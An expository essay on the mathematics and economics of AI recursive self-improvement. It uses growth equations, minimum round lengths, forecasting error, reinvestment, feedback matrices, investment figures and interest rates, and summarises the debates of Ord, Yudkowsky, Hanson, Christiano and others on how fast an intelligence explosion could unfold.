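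These models assume that a computer twice as fast halves the time taken by the whole round. Chip design is often said to be recursive already because engineers use computers. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay that uses Moore's Law as an illustration, tests this claim with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers can use only computers from 1998. If this would delay the next generation of chips only modestly, the pace depends mostly on the engineers' own thinking, and faster computers have so far shortened the rounds only a little.

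AI researchers running on the new chips would think faster with each generation, but someone would still have to manufacture the chips. Suppose that six months of Solomonoff's first two-year round is manufacturing time that faster thinking can't shorten. The rounds would then take 24, 15 and 10.5 months, with later rounds approaching six months. After four years, when computer speed becomes infinite in the original model, it would have doubled only twice. Ord adds that Moore's Law has needed ever more capital as well as labour, and that chips have physical limits.

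### What a minimum generation time does

If each round of improvement must take at least some minimum time, growth can't be faster than it would be if every round had taken that minimum from the start. Only a finite number of rounds can fit before any given date, so growth can't become infinite in a finite time.

The minimum time per round matters even if nobody expects growth to become infinite. In Path 3 of the opening comparison, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, so growth reaches infinity at month 60. Suppose that each doubling is one round, and that rounds get shorter until the next would take less than the minimum time, after which every round takes the minimum.

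| Shortest possible round | Month when the minimum takes hold | Level by then | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 47 | 128 | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 56 | 4,096 | 4,096-fold |
| 1 week | 59 | 262,144 | over a million billion-fold |

In this example, cutting the shortest round from three months to one week prolongs the superexponential period by about a year and makes the exponential growth that follows much faster. Even with three-month rounds, the technology ends up doubling four times as often as it did at the start.

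Ord expects something like this, which is his reason for the path described earlier, from a human-speed exponential through a superexponential period to a machine-speed exponential. Rounds get shorter as AI takes over more of the work, then approach their minimum length. The growth rate therefore rises more and more slowly towards the end of the superexponential period, and a formula fitted to the early part would overestimate later growth. In a fourth and last phase, A nears a ceiling and levels off.

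Ord models the last phase with the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so it is close to k while A is small and falls to k/2 when A reaches K/2. Several things could set K, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a shortage of training data in some fields. Some of these limits could stop progress far below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

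The machine-speed exponential requires both a minimum generation time and rounds that each multiply A by about the same factor. In the ten-round example, every round took the same time, but growth was superexponential throughout because each round increased A by a larger proportion than the one before. If each round added only a fixed amount to A, growth would become linear. Ord finds a constant factor plausible but allows for other rules.

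This assumption may not hold. After rounds stop getting shorter, the number of AI researchers may keep rising with every round, and a larger workforce should get more done in the same three months. In Jones's model, whether the proportional gain also rises depends on the balance between λ, the benefit of extra labour, and β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is greater than β, the proportional gain rises from round to round, and a minimum generation time turns hyperbolic growth into something like the ten-round path. Exponential growth at machine speed would require λ and β to be nearly equal, or some other shortage to limit each round.

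### How long rounds take now

Rounds of improvement in AI vary enormously in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the process that prints the finest patterns on chips) takes decades, improving pre-training takes months, and changing a scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions) takes seconds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that the largest training runs take three months or more, and that hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction.

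Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant slow step in software research, and they mention two ways around them. Developers can keep improving the same model through post-training, meaning any further training or adjustment after the main run, instead of starting from scratch. They can also make training more efficient, so that a model reaches a given level of capability with less training. Greater efficiency shortens a round only if the company settles for the same capability sooner, because a run that uses the savings to produce a more capable model can take as long as before.

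Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far these methods can go, and say that direct evidence on time-intensive steps is lacking. They cite Ord's paper on this point without disputing it. Ord considers a scenario from Eth and Davidson in which AI repeatedly speeds up both the training and the running of its successors. If this continued forever, rounds could shrink fast enough for singular growth, but he expects training time to hit a limit first. He is also doubtful about very short rounds, such as those of an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold. The agent may find some improvements, but it would probably run out of them quickly if the underlying model stayed the same.

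The calculation by Chan and colleagues in the previous section shows how much a three-month round might matter. With p at 1.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the continuous equation gives a 512-fold improvement after 17.3 months. The ninth doubling takes about 16 days, so almost six doublings at that pace would fit inside a three-month training run.

Suppose instead that nothing learned during a three-month round helps with research until the round ends. Software quality starts at 1 and then develops as follows.

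| Months | Continuous equation | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | no value | 109 |
| 30 | no value | 1,960 |

The continuous equation has no value at months 24 and 30 because it reaches infinity at about month 19. With three-month rounds, software quality after 18 months is barely above the 16-fold improvement that a steady 4.5-month doubling time would give. It then grows faster than the steady exponential and passes 512-fold in the round that ends at month 30. On these assumptions, the rounds delay growth by about a year and keep it from reaching infinity at a finite date, but growth is still explosive by the third year. The true delay would probably be smaller, since some improvements help researchers before the next training run ends.

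Ord also has broader reasons for scepticism. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2026 interview, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, with the emphasis on "probably".

### Improvements that overlap

A company starts each round before the previous one finishes. While one model trains, other teams prepare data, improve code and test ideas for the next, so useful results may arrive every week. One might expect so many overlapping rounds to act like a continuous process and bring back the finite end date.

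Rounds of improvement can overlap, but each still involves a delay. Ord gives a continuous version of his model in which the rate of progress at time t is f(A(t − T)), where A is the level of technology. Improvements arrive at every moment, but each builds on the technology as it stood a time T earlier, so a chain of improvements in which each depends on the last still takes T per link. If T is fixed, growth can be superexponential, but A can't become infinite in a finite time. Over the first stretch of length T, progress depends only on past levels of A, which are finite, so A is still finite when the stretch ends. The same reasoning applies to every later stretch.

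Overlap matters more when some improvements speed up research sooner than others. A better debugging tool may help within days, while a new model design takes months. If the fast improvements could continue indefinitely without the slow ones, their shorter delay would limit growth, and three months would be far too long a figure. Ord doubts that improvements to scaffolds could continue this way.

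The continuous equation is a fair approximation as long as A changes little within one round. In the ten-round example, the stepped path is 10 per cent below the smooth one at t = 0.5 and 35 per cent below it at t = 0.8. The error becomes serious only as the doubling time approaches the length of a round.

Burtsev builds a delay into his model. He follows a small extra improvement and asks whether its effects grow or fade over later rounds. They grow if a number R is above 1. R is the boost that better AI gives to research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Only the part of the boost that survives testing and reaches the next system counts. R equals Jones's r, or λ/β, when A measures software efficiency, AI does all the research, and every gain reaches the next system.

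The delay does not affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the effects can grow. Let q be their growth rate, τ (tau) the delay, and h the rate at which research is getting harder, which rises with the speed of research. Near any point on the path,

q + h = hR e^(−qτ)

Dividing by h and letting h become very large removes the first term and leaves e^(qτ) = R, so q can never exceed ln R / τ. The effects can therefore grow at most R-fold in each delay, however much money, computing power or staff a company adds.

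Suppose R is 2, the delay is six months, and h is 1 per year. The effects of an extra improvement then take about 16 months to double. If research runs ten times as fast, the doubling time falls to about seven months, but it stays above six months however fast research runs. Without a delay, the same tenfold increase would cut the doubling time from about eight months to 25 days.

Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay and did not measure it. His simulations show that a transition can be fast even with a delay. He places artificial general intelligence halfway to the model's ceiling and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. Without feedback, moving from the first to the second takes 72 years. In his strongest scenario it takes 0.45 years, less than a single delay, because systems already in use can produce a very large gain before their successors arrive. He stresses that there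 is no direct evidence of how strong the feedback in these scenarios should be.

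## When compound-interest reasoning is a good approximation

A saver who knows the balance and today's interest rate can forecast next month's balance fairly well, even if the rate is slowly rising. Treating the current growth rate as constant also works for short forecasts of a technology that is growing superexponentially. The growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, shows how short the forecast has to be.

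### How quickly the error builds up

The growth rate is g = kA^(p − 1). Differentiating this with respect to time, and using the fact that A grows at rate g, gives

dg/dt = (p − 1)g²

With p above 1, g is rising four times as fast by the time it has doubled.

Over an interval Δ, compound interest at today's rate adds gΔ to the natural logarithm of A. The rise in g during the interval adds a further amount of about

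(p − 1)(gΔ)²/2

which the compound-interest forecast misses. An error of 0.01 in the logarithm is an error of about 1 per cent in A. With p at 1.39, as in the worked example by Chan and colleagues, the forecast is 0.2 per cent too low when gΔ is 0.1 and about 5 per cent too low when gΔ is 0.5.

The error formula is accurate only for short intervals. For longer ones, the full solution of the growth equation gives the true path. In the worked example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the starting growth rate is 13.5 per cent a month, compounded continuously. The table compares the true path with a forecast that holds this rate constant.

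| True level | Month when A reaches it | Forecast for that month | Month when the forecast reaches the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.84 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| 64 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 30.8 |
| 512 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 46.2 |

The compound-interest forecast is 8 per cent too low after one doubling, which is probably within the measurement error of most indicators of AI progress. After three doublings it is about half the true level, and after nine it is too low by a factor of about 50. At month 19, when the equation gives infinity, the forecast is 13 times the starting level.

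Compound interest is therefore a fair approximation for roughly one doubling, however long that doubling takes, because the error depends on gΔ and not on Δ alone. At the start of the example, a one-month forecast is wrong by less than 0.5 per cent. After eight doublings, a forecaster who measures the new growth rate exactly would still expect A to triple in a month when it almost quintuples. With p at 1.39, each doubling takes 24 per cent of the time left before the end date, so the period that can be forecast safely keeps getting shorter.

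When the exponent p is above 1, the approximation lasts longer the closer p is to 1. With p at 1.1, the compound-interest forecast is 1.95 when the true level, A, is 2, and 6.5 when A is 8. With p at 2, the forecasts at those same levels are 1.65 and 2.4. If p is below 1, compound interest overestimates growth. With p at 0.5, the forecast is 39 when A reaches 8.

The short-interval formula also applies when p varies. For any growth rule dA/dt = f(A), the same derivation works with the local value of p at today's level of A. Someone who knows g and that value can forecast the next doubling well.

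### What an extra unit earns

An investor may care less about the whole stock of technology than about what a small addition to it would earn. The average return on the stock is (dA/dt)/A, which is the growth rate g. The marginal return is the extra progress from one more unit of A, which is the derivative of kA^p with respect to A:

pkA^(p − 1) = pg

The marginal return is higher than the average return whenever p is above 1. For example, if a savings account pays 5 per cent on £100 and its rate rises in proportion to the balance, p is 2. With £101, the rate is 5.05 per cent and the yearly interest is £5.10 instead of £5. The extra pound therefore adds 10 pence, half from interest on the pound itself and half from the higher rate on the other £100.

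A small addition grows at rate pg, so it grows by a factor of (A/A₀)^p while the stock grows by a factor of A/A₀. With p at 1.39, after three doublings of the stock, the addition has grown about 18-fold and the stock 8-fold. After nine doublings, the addition has grown about 5,800-fold and the stock 512-fold.

Compound interest at today's average rate is therefore a worse guide to the value of an investment than to the level of the technology. Over the first doubling, the investment's addition to the stock grows 2.6-fold, but compounding at the starting rate g gives 1.84, which is 30 per cent too low. Using pg as the starting rate gives 2.3, which is about as accurate as the forecast for the whole stock.

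The calculation assigns the entire effect of the addition to the investor. If many companies share the technology and each gains in proportion to what it owns, an investor with a share s of the total earns g[1 + s(p − 1)]. With a 10 per cent share and p at 1.39, that is only 4 per cent above the average return. The rest of the benefit goes to other owners, which economists call a spillover. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a similar example of why size matters. A $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1 per cent is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million and a very good one for a company worth $1 billion.

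### Leads in months and leads as ratios

A small addition to A works like a head start. The addition and dA/dt both grow in proportion to A^p, so their ratio, which is the time gained, stays constant. In the worked example, adding 1 per cent at the start means A reaches every later level about two days sooner.

Two companies on the same growth path stay the same amount of time apart, but the ratio between their levels changes. Suppose one is a month ahead of the other, again with p = 1.39.

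| Follower's level | Leader's level | Leader's level divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 142 | 2.2 |
| 512 | 5,400 | 10 |

Under exponential growth, a lead stays constant whether it is measured in time or as a ratio, so either measure is safe to use. A company that is a month ahead on a path growing at 13.5 per cent a month is always about 14 per cent ahead. If p is below 1, the ratio corresponding to a one-month lead shrinks over time.

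Ord warns that faster progress would widen the capability gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. A faster steady exponential is enough to widen the gap, but the gap then levels off. If the doubling time falls from 12 months to 4, the capability advantage from a three-month lead rises from 19 per cent to 68 per cent and stays there. Under superexponential growth, the advantage keeps rising for as long as the acceleration lasts.

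These results are elementary calculus applied to the growth equation, and nobody has measured them in AI companies. They assume no spillovers and no delays. A follower who can copy the leader's methods or hire its staff will catch up by more than the table shows. A delay postpones the return on an addition, and in the worked example the stock grows by 55 per cent in three months.

### Investing now or waiting

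Suppose an investor wants A to be as high as possible on some distant date. The investor can buy additions to A at a fixed price per unit, or keep the money in a bank at a fixed interest rate i and buy later. Money in the bank grows at rate i and an addition to A grows at rate pg, so the investor should buy once pg exceeds i.

If investing is better than the bank today, it stays better under exponential growth because pg always equals g. Superexponential growth raises pg over time, so the better choice can change from waiting to investing when pg passes i.

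For example, let A grow at 4 per cent a year with p at 1.39. If the bank pays 5 per cent, an investor who compares that with the average return would wait. But the marginal return is 5.6 per cent, so the investor should buy now. If the bank pays 8 per cent, the investor should wait about 20 years, until A has grown 2.5-fold and the marginal return has reached 8 per cent. Waiting for the average return to reach 8 per cent would delay the purchase by another 12 years and make the addition about 16 per cent smaller.

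Whether to invest at once depends heavily on what research money buys. If it buys percentage improvements at a constant price, rather than fixed amounts of A, a later purchase adds a larger absolute amount, and investing at once is right only if (p − 1)g exceeds i. For the technology growing at 4 per cent a year, the return to compare with the bank's interest rate then falls from 5.6 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Under exponential growth this return is zero, because a 1 per cent improvement bought today is still a 1 per cent improvement at the end. In the worked example of AI software, it is 5.3 per cent a month, far above ordinary interest rates. Such rapid growth could also change market interest rates, so holding i fixed is a simplification.

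### Reinvestment and the length of a round

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to bonds in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the future of AI. He imagines a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. After 30 years, the friend has received $15,000 and still owns one bond. Reinvesting the payments at the same rate would have turned the $10,000 into about $43,000.

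Like the savings account with a fixed rate, the reinvested bond grows only exponentially. In the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky says that reinvestment does not always produce an explosion, and gives the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart as an example. In the essay's terms, Engelbart's bonds paid too little interest to buy many more bonds, because his inventions made him a better engineer but not by enough to produce many further inventions.

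Yudkowsky adds that if returns rise less than in proportion to effort, progress with feedback will be slower than without it. This seems too strong. If A is the square root of cumulative research effort, and effort increases in proportion to A, then A grows linearly. With constant effort, A would grow only as the square root of time, so feedback speeds up progress even though growth remains slower than exponential. More generally, if A rises as cumulative effort to the power r, feedback gives p = 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 only when r is above 1. This is the earlier formula for automated research with λ equal to 1.

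By 2013 Yudkowsky's central question was how much an AI gains by reinvesting its abilities in better hardware and algorithms. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. The key number is the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. At 1.0006, it was just high enough for the reaction to sustain itself, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

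About 0.6 per cent of those neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without them the factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appeared. If the other neutrons alone had produced a factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling would still have taken about 1,155 rounds, but the average round would have been roughly 1,200 times shorter.

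Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. If the factor is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. If it is far above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an intelligence explosion. But if the factor and the length of the rounds stay constant, even the intelligence explosion is only a very fast exponential.

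The length of a round also affects which investments an AI would choose. Yudkowsky expects a rational investor to choose the investment that multiplies its resources fastest. He compares an investment that returns 100 times the stake after a year with one that returns 1.001 times the stake after an hour. Repeated every hour for a year, the second investment multiplies the stake by about 6,300. For the same reason, he expects an AI to improve its own code before it builds chip factories.

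The comparison depends on the hourly investment staying available. Matching the 100-fold return takes about 192 days of uninterrupted reinvestment, and if the opportunity disappears after one day, the gain is only 2.4 per cent. Yudkowsky accepts that code improvements will eventually reach a ceiling, but thinks an AI could become very capable first.

Yudkowsky also uses marginal returns to interpret human evolution. The brain consumes about a fifth of the body's energy. If a more efficient brain design had left little to gain from further thinking, natural selection should have produced a smaller brain that did the same work for less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He concludes that better designs raised the return on extra brain tissue, and that better AI algorithms might likewise raise the return on hardware. He admits that this is weak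 evidence of how large the returns are.

### Taking the growth rate from history

Kurzweil showed a chart in which Moore's Law continued at its historical pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him why such machines would not speed up chip design. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that designing chips might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it, which would make p exactly 1 in the growth equation. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. He thought the pace of Moore's Law depended on how fast engineers worked, so faster engineers should increase it.

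Hanson was more cautious about departing from measured growth rates. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his 2008 view that progress is gradual, with each technology helping people invent the next, as gears led to steam engines and then railways. He had also modelled an economy that runs software copies of human brains, where investors can turn computers directly into skilled workers and output doubles in a matter of months. That output compounds much faster than today's, but the model does not include workers who design more intelligent successors.

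Yudkowsky objected that an owner of computing power could use it to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds, and would choose whichever gave the highest return. He expected better-designed minds to give the highest return and more minds the lowest, so a model in which computing power only added more minds would underestimate growth. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a formal model did not mean he thought it negligible, since every model has to leave important things out. Yudkowsky accepted this but still thought the omission made the forecast too low.

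Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted new concepts to prove useful on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data, before anyone applied them to the distant future. Yudkowsky's account relied on quantities that nobody had measured, such as the underlying difficulty of chip design. In his defence, Yudkowsky cited the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a statistical pattern can break down when the behaviour behind it changes. By that reasoning, a growth rate produced by human engineers might not hold once AI replaces them.

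The error formula suggests how far each was right. If growth is smooth, a measured rate can be used to forecast the next doubling well, even if Yudkowsky's account is correct. Over several doublings, the forecast depends heavily on p, and neither had an estimate of it.

### Whether investors would get there first

Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected progress to accelerate. He thought AI might double the speed of the whole field's research, then double it again after six months and again after another three. But he thought this acceleration would start from a pace people could already observe. AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as productive as they were, so people could estimate the length of the transition from how long AI was taking to become twice as useful. He expected that to be about a year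 rather than weeks.

This is compound-interest reasoning applied when AI catches up with people. It should work for the first doubling, but Christiano's sequence of shrinking intervals implies that later doublings would come sooner. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to use the method. He also argued that smooth improvements can have abrupt effects, giving the example of a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently with a multiplication factor of 1.001 than with one of 0.999.

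If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total, whereas at 1.001 the total grows without limit. But after 100 rounds, the number present has fallen by only 10 per cent in the first case and risen by 11 per cent in the second. Crossing the threshold of 1 produces a sudden change in calendar time only if the rounds are very short or the factor quickly climbs well above 1.

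Christiano also argues from investors' incentives. If a developer can raise a large sum to build an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to build a less capable AI that would still transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Investors seeking those profits would fund the earlier system. Progress would then come in many well-funded steps, and a small investment would be unlikely to produce a sudden, gigantic return.

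Yudkowsky replied that investors often miss the most important opportunities. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear reactor spent very little compared with the larger fields around them, and no forerunner of Bitcoin handled even a tenth of its transactions. He added that regulation could prevent an earlier AI from earning much. Christiano answered that big jumps mostly happen where few people have invested. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, partly to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led, and he expected spending on advanced AI to be far too high for a similar surprise.

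Christiano's argument is stronger about timing than about competition between companies. Investors who foresee high returns have good reason to invest earlier, which spreads progress over a longer period. But with p above 1 and no spillovers, the marginal return pg is highest at the company already ahead. Investors seeking the best return would then give that company more money, and its lead would grow both in months and as a ratio.

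## Reinvesting revenue in computing power and research

The software loop works with the chips a company already has, while the economic feedback loop also lets it buy more. A more capable model attracts more customers or lets the company charge more, and part of the revenue pays for data centres and researchers, which help produce a still more capable model. Customers' requests and corrections also show where a model fails, and the company can use them to train the next one.

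Cunningham and colleagues apply the same equations to a single company, where output means revenue, and to a whole economy, where output means GDP. They think it self-evident that companies already benefit from the loop, and that this may speed up AI progress even if GDP barely changes. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

### What a fixed share of revenue buys

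Suppose a company owns chips worth K, earns revenue Y from them, and spends a fixed share s of that revenue on more chips:

dK/dt = sY

If revenue is proportional to the stock of chips, so that Y = BK, then K grows at the constant rate sB, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If a company earns £1 a year from each £1 of chips and reinvests half of that revenue in chips, its stock grows at 50 per cent a year.

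If revenue follows Y = BK^p instead, then dK/dt = sBK^p, which is the growth equation with chips in place of technology. The exponent p is now the elasticity of revenue with respect to chips, so growth is superexponential only if doubling the chips more than doubles revenue. The table shows three companies that start out growing at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Each figure is a multiple of the original stock of chips.

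| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 8 | 19 | 55 | 3,100 |

If technology does not change, p is probably below 1, because a company sells first to the customers who will pay most and has to cut prices to fill extra capacity. Suppose p is 0.8. If outside researchers then raise the revenue from any given stock of chips by 5 per cent a year, the company's growth rate settles at 5/(1 − 0.8), or 25 per cent a year, which is still exponential growth.

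The result changes if the company's own growth pays for the better technology. If each 1 per cent increase in chips also brings research that adds 0.4 per cent to revenue, p rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and growth becomes superexponential.

Replacing old chips uses up some of the investment. Chips become obsolete in years rather than decades, as Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* points out. If a fifth of the chips need replacing each year, the company growing at 50 per cent slows to 30 per cent. If it earned less than 40 pence a year from each £1 of chips, its stock of chips would shrink.

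### Technologies that speed one another up

Better software can help design better chips, which can then run more software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors linked in this way. Research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

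The strengths of the links form a feedback matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which progress in one technology speeds up when the level of that technology or another rises by 1 per cent. Here is an invented example with two sectors.

| A 1 per cent rise in the level of | speeds up software progress by | speeds up chip progress by |
|---|---|---|
| software | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| chips | 0.8% | 0.5% |

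Without links between them, each sector would have a p of 0.5 and its growth would slow. Suppose that they are linked, and that software improves by 4 per cent and chips by 3 per cent. Software progress then speeds up by 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8, or 4.4 per cent, and chip progress by 4 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.5, or 3.3 per cent. Each increase is 1.1 times the sector's own improvement.

The number 1.1 is the matrix's dominant, or largest, eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a multiple that applies to all the sectors when their improvements are in the right proportions, here 4 to 3. If the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1, the rate of progress rises by a larger percentage than the level does, so growth accelerates. One sector may still slow down for a while if it starts out growing much faster than the other. With only one technology, the matrix has a single entry, p, and the condition is that p exceeds 1.

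If better software helped chip research less, with 0.2 in place of 0.45, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would slow. For two sectors whose own exponents, a₁ and a₂, are both below 1, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 when

bc > (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

where b and c are the strengths of the links between them. In the original example, bc is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.25. Because b and c are multiplied, help in one direction does nothing for acceleration unless there is also help in the other.

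The formula also shows why a little automation elsewhere can have a large effect. If automation brought software's own exponent to 0.95, the product of the links would only need to exceed 0.025, a tenth of the earlier threshold.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automated software research combined with 5 per cent automation in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. No company has achieved the full automation of software research that the scenario requires, so the 5 per cent figure alone understates how much automation is needed. A minimum generation time would rule out the singularity, but not several years of accelerating growth.

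Cunningham and colleagues use this framework to add the economic loop to the software loop. They assume that investment rises in proportion to output. Progress accelerates if three contributions add up to more than 1: the software loop, computing power and data bought for training, and computing power bought for research. If the software loop contributes 0.7, for example, the purchases need to contribute more than 0.3. Purchases for training could accelerate progress by themselves if higher output funded enough computing power and data to raise output by a still larger proportion. A software loop too weak to accelerate progress on fixed chips may therefore still do so in a company that keeps buying more chips.

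### Revenue and investors' expectations

A company can invest more than it earns if investors expect large profits later, and AI spending has grown partly in this way. Fortune (2025) reports a Bank of America estimate that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle would spend $399 billion on AI capital investment in 2025. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported a Financial Times count of about $725 billion in planned 2026 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up from $410 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, later said the company had raised its own plan to about $220 billion.

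The leading AI developers earn far less than this, although their revenue is growing quickly. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Together, these figures are less than a fifth of the four companies' planned investment.

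The comparison is rough. The large cloud companies also sell AI services, and some of their new data centres will do other work. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot invest all their revenue, because they have to spend part of it on serving customers. Still, the gap is wide enough that lenders, shareholders and profits from older businesses must be funding much of the construction. Fortune cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related companies added more than $200 billion of net new debt to the US dollar credit market in 2025, more than twice the previous year's total and 30 per cent of all net new debt there.

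Outside money can make computing power grow faster even if each chip earns no more than before. A company with £100 million of revenue that borrows £400 million can spend five times its revenue on chips. The faster growth lasts only as long as lenders keep lending. If the chips earn enough to repay the loans, the borrowing has brought forward growth that revenue would have paid for later. If they don't, the investment stops and the company still has the debt.

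A rising share of spending can also look like self-sustaining acceleration. In *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, Slok (2026) puts capital spending by the large cloud companies at 0.3 per cent of GDP in 2019 and 1.4 per cent in 2025, with a consensus forecast of about 3 per cent in each year from 2027 to 2029. The share grew by about 29 per cent a year from 2019 to 2025, and would grow by about 46 per cent a year for the next two years and then stay flat. Spending on telecoms and fibre peaked at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed.

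OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than its spending on computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts that spending at about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025, a 2.2-fold increase. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's chief financial officer said that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. This would suggest that p is above 1 if the extra chips alone had produced the added revenue, but OpenAI's algorithms also improved and more people learned to use existing products.

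### Construction times

Larger investments take longer to produce computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the delay at each scale.

| Investment | Main task | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
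| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip plant | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip plant | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year. Epoch AI expects investors to build ten times as much, see what it earns and then decide whether to continue. They could in principle order a thousandfold increase at once, but a mistake on that scale would be ruinously expensive.

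This makes larger rounds of investment take longer. If three tenfold rounds take two, three and four years, the thousandfold increase takes nine years instead of six with two-year rounds. Growth therefore slows even if every round multiplies computing power by the same factor. Epoch AI estimates that this slowdown would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

Companies can sometimes build data centres faster than the typical one to two years. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding, or open a large site one building at a time. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect may be smaller than it estimated, and says training runs could keep growing for a year or two if companies moved more of their existing chips to training. Spending plans for 2026 show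 no slowdown yet, but capital spending comes before a data centre is finished, so it is a late indicator of construction problems.

Rising prices also limit reinvestment, because the same share of revenue then buys less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that one growing company can buy more chips without much affecting their price, but the whole industry cannot. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, AI demand has been pushing up prices for two years, and memory chips now cost substantially more.

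### The limit set by total output

Spending on AI cannot grow much faster than the economy for long, because it would eventually take up all of the economy's output. Genewein and colleagues estimated that spending on hardware was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If it started from 3 per cent of GDP in 2027 and kept that pace, it would within a year pass 6.6 per cent, Slok's figure for the peak of the American housing boom, and it would exceed the whole of GDP in about four years. Spending growth would have to slow towards the economy's growth rate long before then.

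Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues list electric power, capital and broader economic growth among the possible future limits on computing power. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to scaling, estimates that growth in the computing power used for pre-training will slow from about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After such a slowdown, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050.

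If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but continue. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better chips and algorithms would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year, compared with 11-fold now. Growth could be slower than 4.5-fold, because algorithmic research also uses computing power.

AI could raise the limit by raising GDP. Liberty Street Economics distinguishes a one-time increase in the level of output from a sustained acceleration in its growth. A one-time increase would help very little. If AI permanently made the economy 10 per cent larger, spending that grew 2.5 times a year would reach the new limit only about five weeks after it would have reached the old one. To keep paying for this rapid growth in computing power, AI would have to keep raising the economy's growth rate.

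### Interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow and spend now. Lenders can then demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. A standard formula is

i = θ + ηg

Here i is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ (theta) measures impatience. The number η (eta) measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. With θ at 1 per cent and η at 1, growth of 2 per cent a year implies an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 20 per cent implies 21 per cent.

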